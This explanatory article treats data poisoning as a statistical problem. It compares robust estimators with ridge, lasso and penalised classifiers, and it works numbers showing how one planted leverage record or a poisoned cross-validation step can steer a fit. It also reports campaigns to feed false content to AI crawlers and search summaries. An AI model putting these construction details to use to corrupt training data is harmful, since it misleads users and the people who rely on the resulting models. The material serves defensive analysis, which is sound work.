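# Worst-case guarantees and regularisation as defences against poisoned data in automated pipelines

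## What is a poisoned record, and how is its effect measured?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a computer system uses to learn a model or compute a statistic. It is particularly dangerous in automated pipelines, which run without anyone checking the data or the decision. Such a pipeline collects records, cleans them by fixed rules, fits a model or takes an average, and then acts on the result, for example by paying out a bet or answering a question. A record is one unit of input data, such as a table row, a vote, an image or a document. In statistics, an estimator is any rule that turns a dataset into an output, from a plain average to the training of a neural network. A poisoned record is one that an attacker has added or altered to change what the estimator learns or computes. If k of the n records in a dataset are poisoned, the contamination fraction, usually written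 ε, is k/n.

Defences fall into two broad families. The first consists of estimators with a proven limit on how far k bad records can move the output. The second is regularisation, which covers any method that favours simpler or smoother fits. Regularisation steadies the output on ordinary data but generally comes with no such limit. How much this difference matters depends on what an attacker can do to the data and what counts as damage. Statisticians have been developing precise definitions of both since the 1960s.

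### Where planted records enter

Anyone who can write to one of a pipeline's sources can write to its dataset. A web scraper copies pages whose owners can put anything on them. A rating site counts votes from every account, and one person can open many. A shared sensor stands outdoors, where a passer-by may be able to reach it.

Someone may have falsified temperature readings in April 2026 by tampering with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris. The French forecasting service, Météo-France, runs an automatic weather station there, and Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on April 15 reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, began to fall, and then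 jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while the humidity fell sharply. The readings had also spiked by about 4°C on the evening of April 6, and each spike set that day's maximum. Bets on the two days totalled roughly $1.4 million, with each day drawing more than double the usual volume. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one anonymous trader made $21,398 on a stake of $119, and that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same spike.

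The police had not said what happened when these reports appeared, and forum users guessed that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a cordless hairdryer. Whatever the cause, the bets were vulnerable because they depended on the day's maximum temperature, which a single high reading can set however many ordinary readings surround it. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, so an attacker would have to reach a different thermometer, but still only one. If the contract had used the median of the daily maxima at several stations around Paris, one heated sensor would hardly have mattered. Most data streams don't have outside observers like those who raised the alarm here: bettors, amateur forecasters and Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the site closely because his firm certifies weather insurance there.

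Poisoning has become a form of organised protest on the web. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project launched that January which gives website owners links to code containing logic errors and other bugs. The owners hide the links in their pages in the hope that AI companies' crawlers will collect the code. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement that aimed to make future models less useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers coordinated to post the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and that for some time the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it to users who asked. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the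 group because the posts were clearly satire. Not all planted records are meant as sabotage. Robbie Ford, a media researcher, told AdNews that brands do something functionally similar when they write pages to steer AI answers.

Search summaries like this one often draw on pages fetched when a user asks a question, so the rabies posts may never have entered a training set. They were still poisoned records, because the system computed its answer from them.

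### Poisoned data, adversarial inputs and plain mistakes

Poisoning tampers with the data that a model learns from. In a better-known attack, the attacker leaves that data alone and gives the finished model a crafted input, known as an adversarial example. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, recall the standard case, in which small, carefully chosen changes to an image lead a neural network to a wrong decision, though a person would hardly notice them. Such an input spoils only the output it was made for, whereas a poisoned record can spoil every output the model gives from then on, including outputs about people who have nothing to do with the attacker.

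An attacker who makes an adversarial example usually controls the whole input but may change it only slightly, while a poisoning attacker usually controls a few records and may give them any values. Lai and Bayraktar apply the first kind of limit to datasets. Their attacker can alter all n records, subject to a cap on the average change. If the average change is at most η, the mean of the records moves by at most η. The attacker can make any sensible estimate of the centre move at least that far by shifting every record by η. The mean is therefore as good as any estimator against slight changes to all the records, even though a single extreme record can ruin it. Lai and Bayraktar find more generally that the estimator least sensitive to small changes everywhere does poorly against outliers. A proof about k bad records therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who slightly changes every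 record.

Most bad records are accidents. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists causes of contamination that range from curators' errors to deliberate poisoning. A worst-case limit also covers accidents, since it holds for any values the bad records might take. But a cleaning rule that catches misplaced decimal points has not been shown to work against someone who knows the rule and plants values just inside it. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, point out that some outliers are the most valuable records in the file, such as frauds, tumours on a scan, or the readings that revealed the ozone hole. An estimator that discounts distant records discounts these as well.

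### What the attacker may do

A contamination model is an exact statement of the attacker's powers. The oldest in common use goes back to Peter Huber in 1964. Each record comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε, so that the data follow the mixture

F = (1 − ε)D + εH.

The attacker can choose any H but must do so before any records exist. In effect, this attacker can only add records. In a more realistic version, the attacker reads the clean records first and then adds new ones. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that security researchers commonly mean this version by "data poisoning".

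Kamath concentrates on a stronger attacker. Under strong contamination, n clean records are drawn from D, and the attacker inspects them all before replacing any εn of them with arbitrary values. Replacement is worse than addition because the attacker can also remove inconvenient clean records. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats deletion alone as a third case and observes that an attacker who can replace records can imitate one who only adds or only deletes them.

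The right model of poisoning depends on the pipeline. Someone who posts pages for a scraper to collect can add documents but can't remove other people's. Someone who has the database password or can tamper with a thermometer can replace the original data.

For a given algorithm, an attacker who sees the data first can have far more influence than one who doesn't. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* describes an algorithm whose output on a large sample a blind attacker can barely influence, but an attacker who sees the data can change completely. For the task as a whole, the same paper proved that the two attackers are equivalent when they add records, meaning that if some method withstands the blind attacker, some method also withstands the other. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extended the result to deletion and replacement. The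 method that withstands the attacker who sees the data needs a larger sample, and the extra data can be necessary. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) found sharp separations between the two attackers for the problem of testing a mean, so a cautious designer assumes that the attacker has seen the data.

Heavy-tailed noise is different from all of these, although it looks much the same on a plot, with most records close together and a few far away. Nobody interferes with the data in the heavy-tailed model. The distribution occasionally produces extreme values, as happens with incomes and insurance claims, and the theory assumes little more than a finite variance. The ordinary mean still works tolerably well. With n records and standard deviation σ, its error is at most σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 records with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the mean is within 0.1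 of the truth with probability at least 99%, whatever the shape of the tails. But an attacker who changes just one of those 10,000 records can make the error arbitrarily large.

Extreme values that arise by chance do not depend on the estimator and are seldom very large, whereas an attacker chooses the size and direction of a corruption after seeing the estimator and the rest of the data. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) proves a precise relation between the two. If an estimator uses no internal randomness and gives acceptable answers with probability at least 0.9 when an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the records, then on uncorrupted data, even heavy-tailed data, its probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of records grows. In outline, the proof starts with datasets that give an acceptable answer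 under every corruption of up to a tenth of their records. Every dataset that differs from one of these in at most a tenth of its records therefore also gives an acceptable answer, and together these datasets include nearly every one that chance could produce.

Robustness to heavy-tailed data does not imply robustness to poisoning. Cherapanamjeri and Lee show that some estimators of a high-dimensional mean are optimal under heavy tails, yet no preprocessing step can make them safe against an attacker unless it removes almost all of the attacker's outliers. Good performance on messy real-world data, which is the evidence available for most pipelines, is therefore weak evidence of resistance to poisoning.

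### The breakdown point

The bluntest measure of damage is the number of bad records it takes to make an estimate worthless. The idea goes back to the doctoral thesis of the statistician Frank Hampel, and the version for a dataset of fixed size is due to David Donoho and Huber in 1983. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) gives it in the following form. Let T be the estimator and X a dataset of n records. Then the breakdown point is

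ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup |T(X′)| = ∞ },

where X′ runs over all datasets that differ from X in m records. In words, it is the smallest share of records that, if the attacker may replace them at will, can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

A clean dataset contains nine records: 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22. Their mean and their median, the middle value, are both 17. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the records at each end and averages the rest. With a share of 20%, rounded down to a whole number of records, it drops the 12 and the 22 and is also 17. An attacker who wants a high answer then replaces each of the k smallest records with 1,000.

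| Records replaced (k) | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 126.8 | 18.1 | 18 |
| 2 | 236.3 | 158.9 | 19 |
| 3 | 345.8 | 299.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 455.1 | 439.9 | 22 |
| 5 | 564.3 | 580.1 | 1,000 |

A planted value of a million would distort the mean more than 1,000 does. Because one bad record can move the mean by any amount, its breakdown point is 1/9, and in general 1/n, the lowest possible value. The trimmed mean discards one record at the top, so it withstands one planted value but not two. Its breakdown point is 2/9, which matches the general formula (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n that *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives for trimming a share α at each end, where ⌊αn⌋ is αn rounded down. To break the median, an attacker must control the middle position, which takes five of the nine records. As n grows, the median's breakdown point approaches 1/2.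 In large samples, no estimator that shifts with the data when all records shift together can do better, because once planted records outnumber genuine ones, the data can't show which group is which.

Published figures for the same estimator can differ slightly because conventions vary. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the largest share of poisoned records that the estimator still tolerates, so the median of the nine numbers gets 4/9 instead of 5/9. If the attacker adds records instead of replacing them, the mean breaks at 1/(n + 1).

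A more serious difficulty is that real data are never infinite. A temperature feed may reject anything above 60°C, and a rating site accepts only one to five stars. No attack can send an average of such data to infinity, so under a literal reading of the definition the average never breaks down. One remedy is to say that an estimator has broken down when it reaches the edge of its permitted range, though statisticians dispute whether that should count. The *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, part of a long exchange over the definition, objects to one rival proposal, arguing that all data and statistics have finite precision, so no reasonable definition can depend on a continuum of values.

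When each record's value is bounded, poisoned records can move the average only by a limited amount. If every vote lies between one and five stars, an attacker who replaces a share ε of the votes moves the average by at most 4ε stars. With 5% of the votes, that is a fifth of a star, which may still be enough to reorder a ranking. Lecué and Lerasle report the same effect for classifiers. They note that when outliers make up a share ε of the data, a classifier's error rate on the full dataset differs from its rate on the clean part by at most 2ε. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimise a substitute such as the squared error. The substitute has no upper limit, so the bound does not apply to it.

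### Maximum bias

The fourth row of replacements in the table shows what the breakdown point leaves out. With four bad records the median has not broken down, yet it stands at 22, the largest honest value in the set. Maximum bias measures this kind of damage: it is the furthest an estimate can be moved by a given contamination fraction below the breakdown point. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, define it over Huber's model. For a single number the definition reduces to

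B(ε) = sup |T(F) − T(D)|,

where F ranges over every mixture (1 − ε)D + εH. They call it a more powerful notion than the breakdown point, which is just the value of ε at which B(ε) becomes infinite, and say that people usually neglect it because the derivations are hard.

For the median of normal data the derivation is short. Let the clean records follow the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write Φ(x) for the share of that distribution below x. The attacker does most harm by placing all the added records far out on one side, say the right. Then only clean records lie to the left of the new median m, and they must make up half of the whole dataset:

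(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, and so Φ(m) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.556 and m is about 0.14. An attacker who can set one record in ten to any value can therefore move the median by at most about 0.14 standard deviations. The exact positions of the bad records don't matter, as long as they lie beyond m.

An attacker who replaces records moves the median further, because each replacement removes a clean record from the left of the median and adds a planted one on the right. The median moves to the point m that had a share 1/2 + ε of the clean records below it, so Φ(m) = 1/2 + ε. For large samples of normal data, the two attackers compare as follows.

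| Contamination fraction | Shift of the median, records added | Shift of the median, records replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 0.524 |
| 30% | 0.566 | 0.842 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1.282 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

At low contamination the shift is nearly proportional to ε, about 1.25ε standard deviations for added records. Adrover and Ruiz call this slope the contamination sensitivity. As ε approaches one half, the shift grows without limit, though slowly for normal data. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error between k = n/5 and k = n/2 by a multiple of σ√log(en/(n − 2k)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. This expression stays modest until k is almost n/2. The shift would grow faster if the clean data had longer tails.

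Huber showed in 1964 that, among estimators that shift along with the data, none has a smaller maximum bias than the median, so no such rule can improve on 0.14. The argument behind this result applies to defences in general. At 10% contamination, an attacker could produce the same distribution of records from two different clean populations, either by adding records on the right of one centred at 0 or by adding records on the left of one centred at 0.28. An analyst who sees this distribution cannot tell which population it came from, however many records there are, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

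Collecting more data at the same contamination fraction does not reduce the error caused by contamination. Kamath writes the error of the median as the sum of two terms, one of order 1/√n for sampling noise and one of order ε for contamination, and only the first shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 records of normal data, the sampling error of the median is about 0.0125 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the error that an attacker controlling 10% of the records can cause. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) notes that analysts commonly keep using formulas for purely normal data when contamination is present. In this example, such a formula gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.025 around an estimate that may be off by 0.14, in which case the interval would miss the true value.

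### Finite, small or unchanged

A method described as robust to k bad records may offer any of three guarantees, and what a pipeline can safely do with the output depends on which one it offers.

A breakdown point provides the weakest guarantee, which is that the output stays finite. The only assumption it needs about the honest records is that they are finite. The guarantee is loose enough that a median of 22 in the example above satisfies it.

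A bound on maximum bias guarantees that the error stays small, provided the clean records meet certain assumptions. A scientist estimating a quantity usually wants this kind of guarantee. The figure of 0.14 assumes that the clean data are normal with a known spread. If they are not, the true limit may be larger, and the poisoned dataset may not reveal this.

Many pipelines only have to produce a yes or no, or a choice from a list, rather than a quantity. For them, the useful guarantee is that this particular answer would be the same if any k records were different. A proof of this is called a certificate. Suppose a pipeline acts when the median of the nine numbers is at least 15, and the median is 17. By replacing large values with tiny ones, an attacker can lower it to 16 with one record, 15 with two and 14 with three. The decision can therefore be certified against two replaced records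 but not three, even though replacing four cannot move the median arbitrarily far.

The number of poisoned records an attacker needs also depends on the contamination model. If 100 people vote and option A beats option B by 60 to 40, an attacker who can change votes needs to change ten to force a tie, since each changed vote closes the gap by two. An attacker who can only add votes needs twenty, since each added vote closes the gap by one.

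A certificate of this sort is calculated from the dataset in hand, without assumptions about how the honest records arose, so it does not guarantee that the answer is right. A program that always prints "yes" has a perfect certificate against any number of poisoned records. If the attacker's records are already in the file, the certificate establishes that removing or correcting up to k of them would not change the answer, so the clean data would have given the same one. That is often enough, provided the clean data would have given a sensible answer.

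The guarantee a defender needs depends on the attacker's goal. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted attacks that aim for outputs the attacker has chosen. A guarantee of small average error may be adequate against the first kind, but it can offer little protection against the second, because an attacker who wants one loan approved or one product ranked first can succeed while the average error hardly changes.

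### What regularisation is for

Regularisation was developed for a different problem. Fitting a model with many coefficients to a modest sample produces coefficients that reflect chance features of that sample, and a second, equally clean sample from the same source would give rather different ones. This variation is the model's variance. A common way to reduce it is to minimise the misfit to the data plus a penalty, equal to the penalty strength λ times a measure of the size of the coefficients. Stopping the training early has a similar effect, and so does data augmentation, which trains the model on slightly altered copies of the records.

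The simplest case is an average. Choosing θ to minimise Σ(xᵢ − θ)² + λθ² gives θ = Σxᵢ/(n + λ), which is the ordinary mean pulled towards zero. For the nine numbers and λ = 1 it is 15.3 instead of 17. The estimate is biased, but its variance is the mean's multiplied by (n/(n + λ))², which is smaller. On noisy data with many coefficients, the lower variance often easily justifies the bias, which is why regularisation is close to universal in machine learning. But this variance is measured between clean samples, and a method can do very well by that measure and still have the breakdown point of the mean, as Lecué and Lerasle report of the lasso, a popular regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients.

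## What does regularisation do to a bad record?

A penalty on large coefficients shrinks the coefficient that one bad record produces, but it does not prevent a huge one. At any fixed penalty strength, an attacker can cancel the reduction by planting a more extreme record.

### Ridge and lasso

In linear regression, record i has p features, xᵢ₁ to xᵢₚ, and a response yᵢ, which is the number to predict. The model predicts yᵢ as the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient βⱼ. The gap between yᵢ and the prediction is the residual. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and the two most common forms of regularised regression add a penalty to that sum:

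ridge: minimise Σᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼxᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λΣⱼβⱼ²

lasso: minimise Σᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼxᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λΣⱼ|βⱼ|

The index i runs over the n records and j over the p coefficients. With λ = 0 both methods reduce to least squares, and as λ grows the coefficients shrink towards zero. The lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model. Some authors multiply λ by n, which only changes its scale.

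With a single feature, the ridge estimate is β = Σxy/(Σx² + λ). Suppose 100 clean records all have x = 1 and y = 2, so the true slope is 2, and an attacker adds one record with x = 1 and y = 1,000.

| λ | Clean estimate | Estimate with the planted record | Planted y that would give 11.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 11.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10.8 | 1,119 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 2,188 |

A ridge penalty of 100 halves both the clean and the attacked estimates. The attacked estimate is about six times the clean one in every row, because ridge shrinks the genuine and planted contributions by the same factor. The last column shows the planted value needed to undo the shrinkage, which is 2,188 instead of 1,000. The lasso instead subtracts from the slope, taking off about half a unit at λ = 100 however large the planted value is. This gives a clean estimate of 1.5 and an attacked estimate of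 11.4.

The attacker can do better by choosing x as well. A record with x = 1,000 and y = −5,000 gives a ridge slope of −5.00 at λ = 0 and still −5.00 at λ = 100. Even at λ = 10,000, a penalty that would shrink the clean estimate to 0.02, the slope is −4.95. The planted record adds a million to Σx², so adding λ changes little. Its features lie far from the rest, so it can tilt the whole line. Statisticians call such a record a leverage point.

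The same thing happens with many features. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) derives how fast the lasso's coefficients change when a tiny share of contamination enters the data. The bad record enters the formula as the product of its feature value and its residual, neither of which has an upper limit, and the penalty adds only a constant. Coefficients that the lasso has already set to zero are sure to stay there only if the contamination is vanishingly small. A sufficiently extreme record can bring a dropped feature back.

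### Why one record is enough

Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse Least Trimmed Squares Regression for Analyzing High-Dimensional Large Data Sets*, proved that the lasso's breakdown point is only 1/n, despite its penalty. They assume, for contradiction, that no single planted record can make the coefficient vector longer than some limit M. The attacker then plants a record whose first feature is τ, whose other features are zero and whose response is γτ, with γ = M + 2.

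A fit with first coefficient γ and all others zero predicts this record perfectly. Its penalised loss is the sum of squared residuals on the clean records plus the penalty λγ, and neither term depends on τ. Any fit of length M + 1 or less has a first coefficient at least 1 below γ, so it misses the planted record by at least τ and has a penalised loss of at least τ². The attacker makes τ large enough for τ² to exceed the penalised loss of the first fit. The minimising fit must then be longer than M + 1, which contradicts the supposed limit.

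In the one-feature example, suppose the attacker wants a lasso with λ = 100 to return a slope above 50. At a slope of 51, the squared residuals on the clean records sum to 240,100 and the penalty is 5,100, for a total of 245,200. The attacker plants a record with x = 500 and y = 25,500, which lies exactly on the line with slope 51. Any slope of 50 or less misses this record by at least 500, which adds at least 250,000 in squared residuals. The lasso returns a slope of 50.98. The penalty made up about 2% of the total that the attacker had to exceed.

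The theorem applies to any symmetric convex loss that is zero only at a zero residual, including squared error. Under the theorem, only versions that leave out the worst-fitting records, such as sparse least trimmed squares, have a higher breakdown point.

### Absolute errors and leverage points

Squaring gives large residuals enormous weight, so an obvious fix is to replace the squares with absolute values. The LAD-lasso (for "least absolute deviations") does this by minimising Σᵢ|yᵢ − Σⱼxᵢⱼβⱼ| + λΣⱼ|βⱼ|. In the first attack, with λ = 10, the planted record with x = 1 and y = 1,000 now leaves the slope at exactly 2, because it counts for no more than any one of the 100 clean records.

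A leverage point defeats it. If the planted record has x = 200 and y = 10,000, raising the slope by 1 cuts the planted residual by 200 but adds 100 to the clean residuals and 10 to the penalty. The total keeps falling until the line passes through the planted record, at a slope of 50. Any planted x above 110 would also pull the line through the planted record.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, describe the same weakness in regression with the Huber loss, which squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones. A single record with both a bad response and bad features can do unlimited damage, so they screen the features for outliers before fitting. Least squares and least absolute deviations already have an asymptotic breakdown point of 0% without a penalty, as Zuo (2025) notes in *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the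 penalized least trimmed squares*, and adding one does not change it.

Alfons and colleagues ran simulations that give an idea of how much damage bad records do when nobody has optimised them. They contaminated 10% of the records and measured the root mean squared prediction error on fresh, clean data.

| Data | Method | No contamination | Bad responses | Bad responses and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
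| 150 records, 50 features | Lasso | 1.18 | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| 150 records, 50 features | LAD-lasso | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| 100 records, 1,000 features | Lasso | 0.62 | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| 100 records, 1,000 features | LAD-lasso | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.17 |

The LAD-lasso performs well here, even with leverage points. In the larger problem, the lasso missed 71% of the relevant features when the outliers had bad features too. But when the outliers formed a tight cluster and had responses that ran against the true relation, which is something like what an attacker would choose, the errors of both methods rose steadily with the size of those responses.

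### Bounded coefficients and useless classifiers

The coefficients of penalised logistic regression stay finite whatever the attacker plants, which seems to contradict all this. The method predicts a label y, coded as +1 or −1, from the sign of a score s, which is an intercept plus the features multiplied by their coefficients. Its loss on a record is log(1 + e^(−ys)). If the intercept and all the coefficients are zero, the loss on every record is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever values the record contains. The best fit minimises the average loss plus the penalty, so that total can't exceed log 2. With a ridge penalty of λΣβⱼ², Σβⱼ² is therefore at most 0.69/λ, and at λ = 0.01 the length of the coefficient vector is at most about 8.3.

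Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, prove this for a wide class of classifiers. The argument fails for the lasso with unrestricted responses because the all-zero fit has a loss of Σyᵢ², which the attacker can make arbitrarily large. If the pipeline caps the responses, the lasso's coefficients are bounded too.

By the classical definition, penalised logistic regression never breaks down. *Robust Penalized Estimators for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2023) calls the concept "rather vacuous" for penalised estimators of this kind, which favour zero and so do not shift with the data as a mean does. An estimator that always returned zero would never break down either. A high breakdown point is therefore little evidence that a penalised method is robust, but the lasso's breakdown point of 1/n still corresponds to an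 attack that works.

Zhao and colleagues show that one bad record can push a classifier's error rate close to the 50% expected from random guessing, even when the coefficients stay finite. They drew 100 records from each of two classes, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible rule uses only the sign of the first feature and errs on about 16% of cases. They then replaced one positive record with an outlier near (−240, 0). The error rate rose to 44.5% for a penalised support vector machine, another linear classifier, and to 45% for logistic regression without a penalty.

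The correct first coefficient for logistic regression is about 2, which gives the outlier a score of about −480 and a loss of about 480. The all-zero fit has a total loss of only 139 across all 200 records. Logistic regression therefore drops the first feature and uses the second, which carries no information about the class. A penalty helps little because shrinking every coefficient by the same factor does not change the direction of the decision boundary.

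For this reason, Zhao and colleagues measure failure by the direction of the coefficient vector. Their angular breakdown point is the smallest share of bad records that can turn this vector at least 90 degrees away from the correct one. For linear classifiers whose loss has no upper limit, it is 1/n, or one record in a dataset of n, with or without a penalty.

The penalty can add to the damage. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes "implosion" breakdown, in which outliers push a relevant coefficient towards zero rather than towards infinity. In a lasso fit with many irrelevant features, the penalty can then remove the relevant feature.

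### Choosing λ from poisoned data

The results so far take λ as given, but analysts usually choose it from the data by K-fold cross-validation. *Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation* (Kepplinger and Wei, 2024) describes the usual steps. The software splits the records at random into K parts, called folds. For each candidate λ, it leaves out each fold in turn, fits the model to the others and predicts the records in the omitted fold. It then selects the λ with the smallest root mean squared prediction error.

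Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that cross-validation draws its training and validation records from the same dataset, so neither can be trusted if that dataset is poisoned. The table shows how much this matters in the one-feature ridge example, using cross-validation that leaves out one record at a time and candidate values of λ from 0 to 10,000.

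| Planted record | λ chosen | Resulting slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 |
| x = 1, y = 1,000 | 227 | 3.66 |
| x = 1,000, y = 50,000 | 0 | 50.0 |
| x = 1,000, y = −5,000 | 10,000 | −4.95 |

In the second row, cross-validation partly repairs the damage. The planted record inflates the slope, which then predicts the clean records badly, so cross-validation selects a larger λ. If the candidate values of λ went high enough, even a planted value of a million would move the slope only to about 4. But λ applies to every coefficient in the model, and a penalty of 227 would shrink another, uncorrupted slope of 2, estimated from 100 records like these, to 0.61.

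An attacker with a leverage point can push λ up or down. The record with y = 50,000 produces by far the largest prediction error when it is left out. That error is smallest when the slope is steepest, so the procedure turns the penalty off. The record with y = −5,000 pushes λ to the top of its range, but even there the penalty is too weak to matter.

*Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) likewise finds that cross-validation tends to intensify the effect of single records. The problem remains even with a robust fitting method if the score that selects λ is an ordinary average. Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, tested this on simulated datasets of 150 records with 40 features, of which five mattered. On clean data, one of their robust estimators kept 93% of the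 relevant features when ordinary cross-validation chose λ. With 5% outliers, it kept 8%, and its squared error in the coefficients was 4.97, close to the 5 that an all-zero estimate would score. When the cross-validation score also used a bounded loss, the estimator kept 96% of the relevant features and the error fell to 1.30.

Other robust scores follow the same idea. Alfons and colleagues suggest ignoring a fixed share of the largest prediction errors, and *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) gives suspected outliers less weight within each fold. Kepplinger and Wei warn that even a median of the prediction errors can fail. The objective of a highly robust estimator usually has several local minima, and the best one may follow the honest records in one fold and the outliers in another. A fit that follows the outliers predicts honest records badly,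 and these errors, together with those on the real outliers, can outnumber the useful ones. In practice, different random splits of the same data often lead to very different choices of λ.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead choose the regularisation strength, λ, on a small trusted validation set. This keeps planted records out of the data used to score each λ, but they can still be in the data used to fit the model. In another simulation, Zhao and colleagues planted one outlier among 100 training records and chose the settings on a separate set of 100. Once the outlier was extreme enough, penalised logistic regression still did about as badly as random guessing.

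## Which changes to the data does regularisation guard against?

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents a lasso fit as the best answer to a worst-case adversary, and says the fit "offers strong guarantees in uncertain or noisy environments". This is correct for the textbook's adversary, who may alter every record, but only slightly. One extreme record can still defeat the lasso, as well as ridge and penalised classifiers.

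### Small shifts in the feature columns

Think of the dataset as a table with one row per record and one column per feature. Let r be the list of n residuals and ‖r‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, studied an adversary who adds a shift to each feature column in order to make ‖r‖ as large as possible. No column's shift may be longer than c. For any fixed coefficients, they proved, the worst shifts raise the misfit to exactly

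‖r‖ + cΣⱼ|βⱼ|.

Shifting column j by a vector of length at most c changes the residual vector r by at most c|βⱼ| in length, so shifting all the columns can't increase the total misfit by more than cΣ|βⱼ|. The adversary reaches this limit by shifting every column parallel to r, with the sign that makes each residual larger. The worst shift therefore changes each record in proportion to its existing residual.

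Choosing the coefficients with the smallest worst-case misfit is thus the same as minimising ‖r‖ plus a lasso penalty. If the limit c applies to the combined length of all the shifts, the penalty becomes c‖β‖, which depends on the length of the coefficient vector, as in ridge. Either way, if the true table lies within the permitted shifts of the recorded one, the model's misfit to the true data is guaranteed not to exceed the minimised total.

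The permitted shifts are small, though. In a dataset of 10,000 records, a feature whose values are all about 1 has a column of length 100. A limit of c = 1 covers an adversary who moves every value by 0.01, or one value by 1. Covering an adversary who moves one value by 1,000 would require c = 1,000. But once c exceeds the length of a column, the adversary could erase that feature entirely, so the best coefficient for it is zero. A defender who chose c = 1,000 in advance would therefore get a coefficient of zero for this feature even on clean data.

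The ordinary lasso squares the misfit. Xu and his co-authors note that this only changes the penalty strength, but the conversion depends on the data. A lasso fit with strength λ protects against column shifts of length c = λ/(2‖r‖), where r holds the residuals of that fit. A bad response increases ‖r‖, so at a fixed λ it weakens the protection. In the earlier example of 100 clean records with x = 1 and y = 2, a lasso with λ = 100 leaves ‖r‖ = 5, so c is 10. After the attacker adds a record with x = 1 and y = 1,000, ‖r‖ is about 993 and c falls to 0.05.

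Classifiers have a similar guarantee with a different limit on the adversary. In a support vector machine, each record has a loss of max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label and s the score. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that minimising the total loss plus a penalty c‖β‖ is equivalent to minimising the worst-case total loss when an adversary may move the records by a combined distance of c, provided that no linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Moving a record by a distance d changes its score, and therefore its loss, by at most d‖β‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖β‖ to the total. An adversary can add that full amount by moving one misclassified record the whole distance c.

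This guarantee does cover a single record that moves a long way, but the penalty required can make the classifier useless. Zhao and colleagues' outlier near (−240, 0), in a class centred at (1, 0), had moved about 241 units, so a defender would need c = 241 to cover it. Lengthening the coefficient vector by one unit would then add 241 to the penalty but reduce the total loss on their 200 clean records by at most about 200. The best coefficient vector is therefore zero, which cannot tell the classes apart.

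### When the equivalence is exact

An engineer might prefer a simpler promise, that the model allows for an error of up to c in every entry of the table. Each residual can then grow by cΣ|βⱼ|. For a fit that minimises absolute errors, the total grows by ncΣ|βⱼ|, so the LAD-lasso with that penalty gives exactly this protection. For least squares, the worst-case misfit is

√(Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + cΣⱼ|βⱼ|)²),

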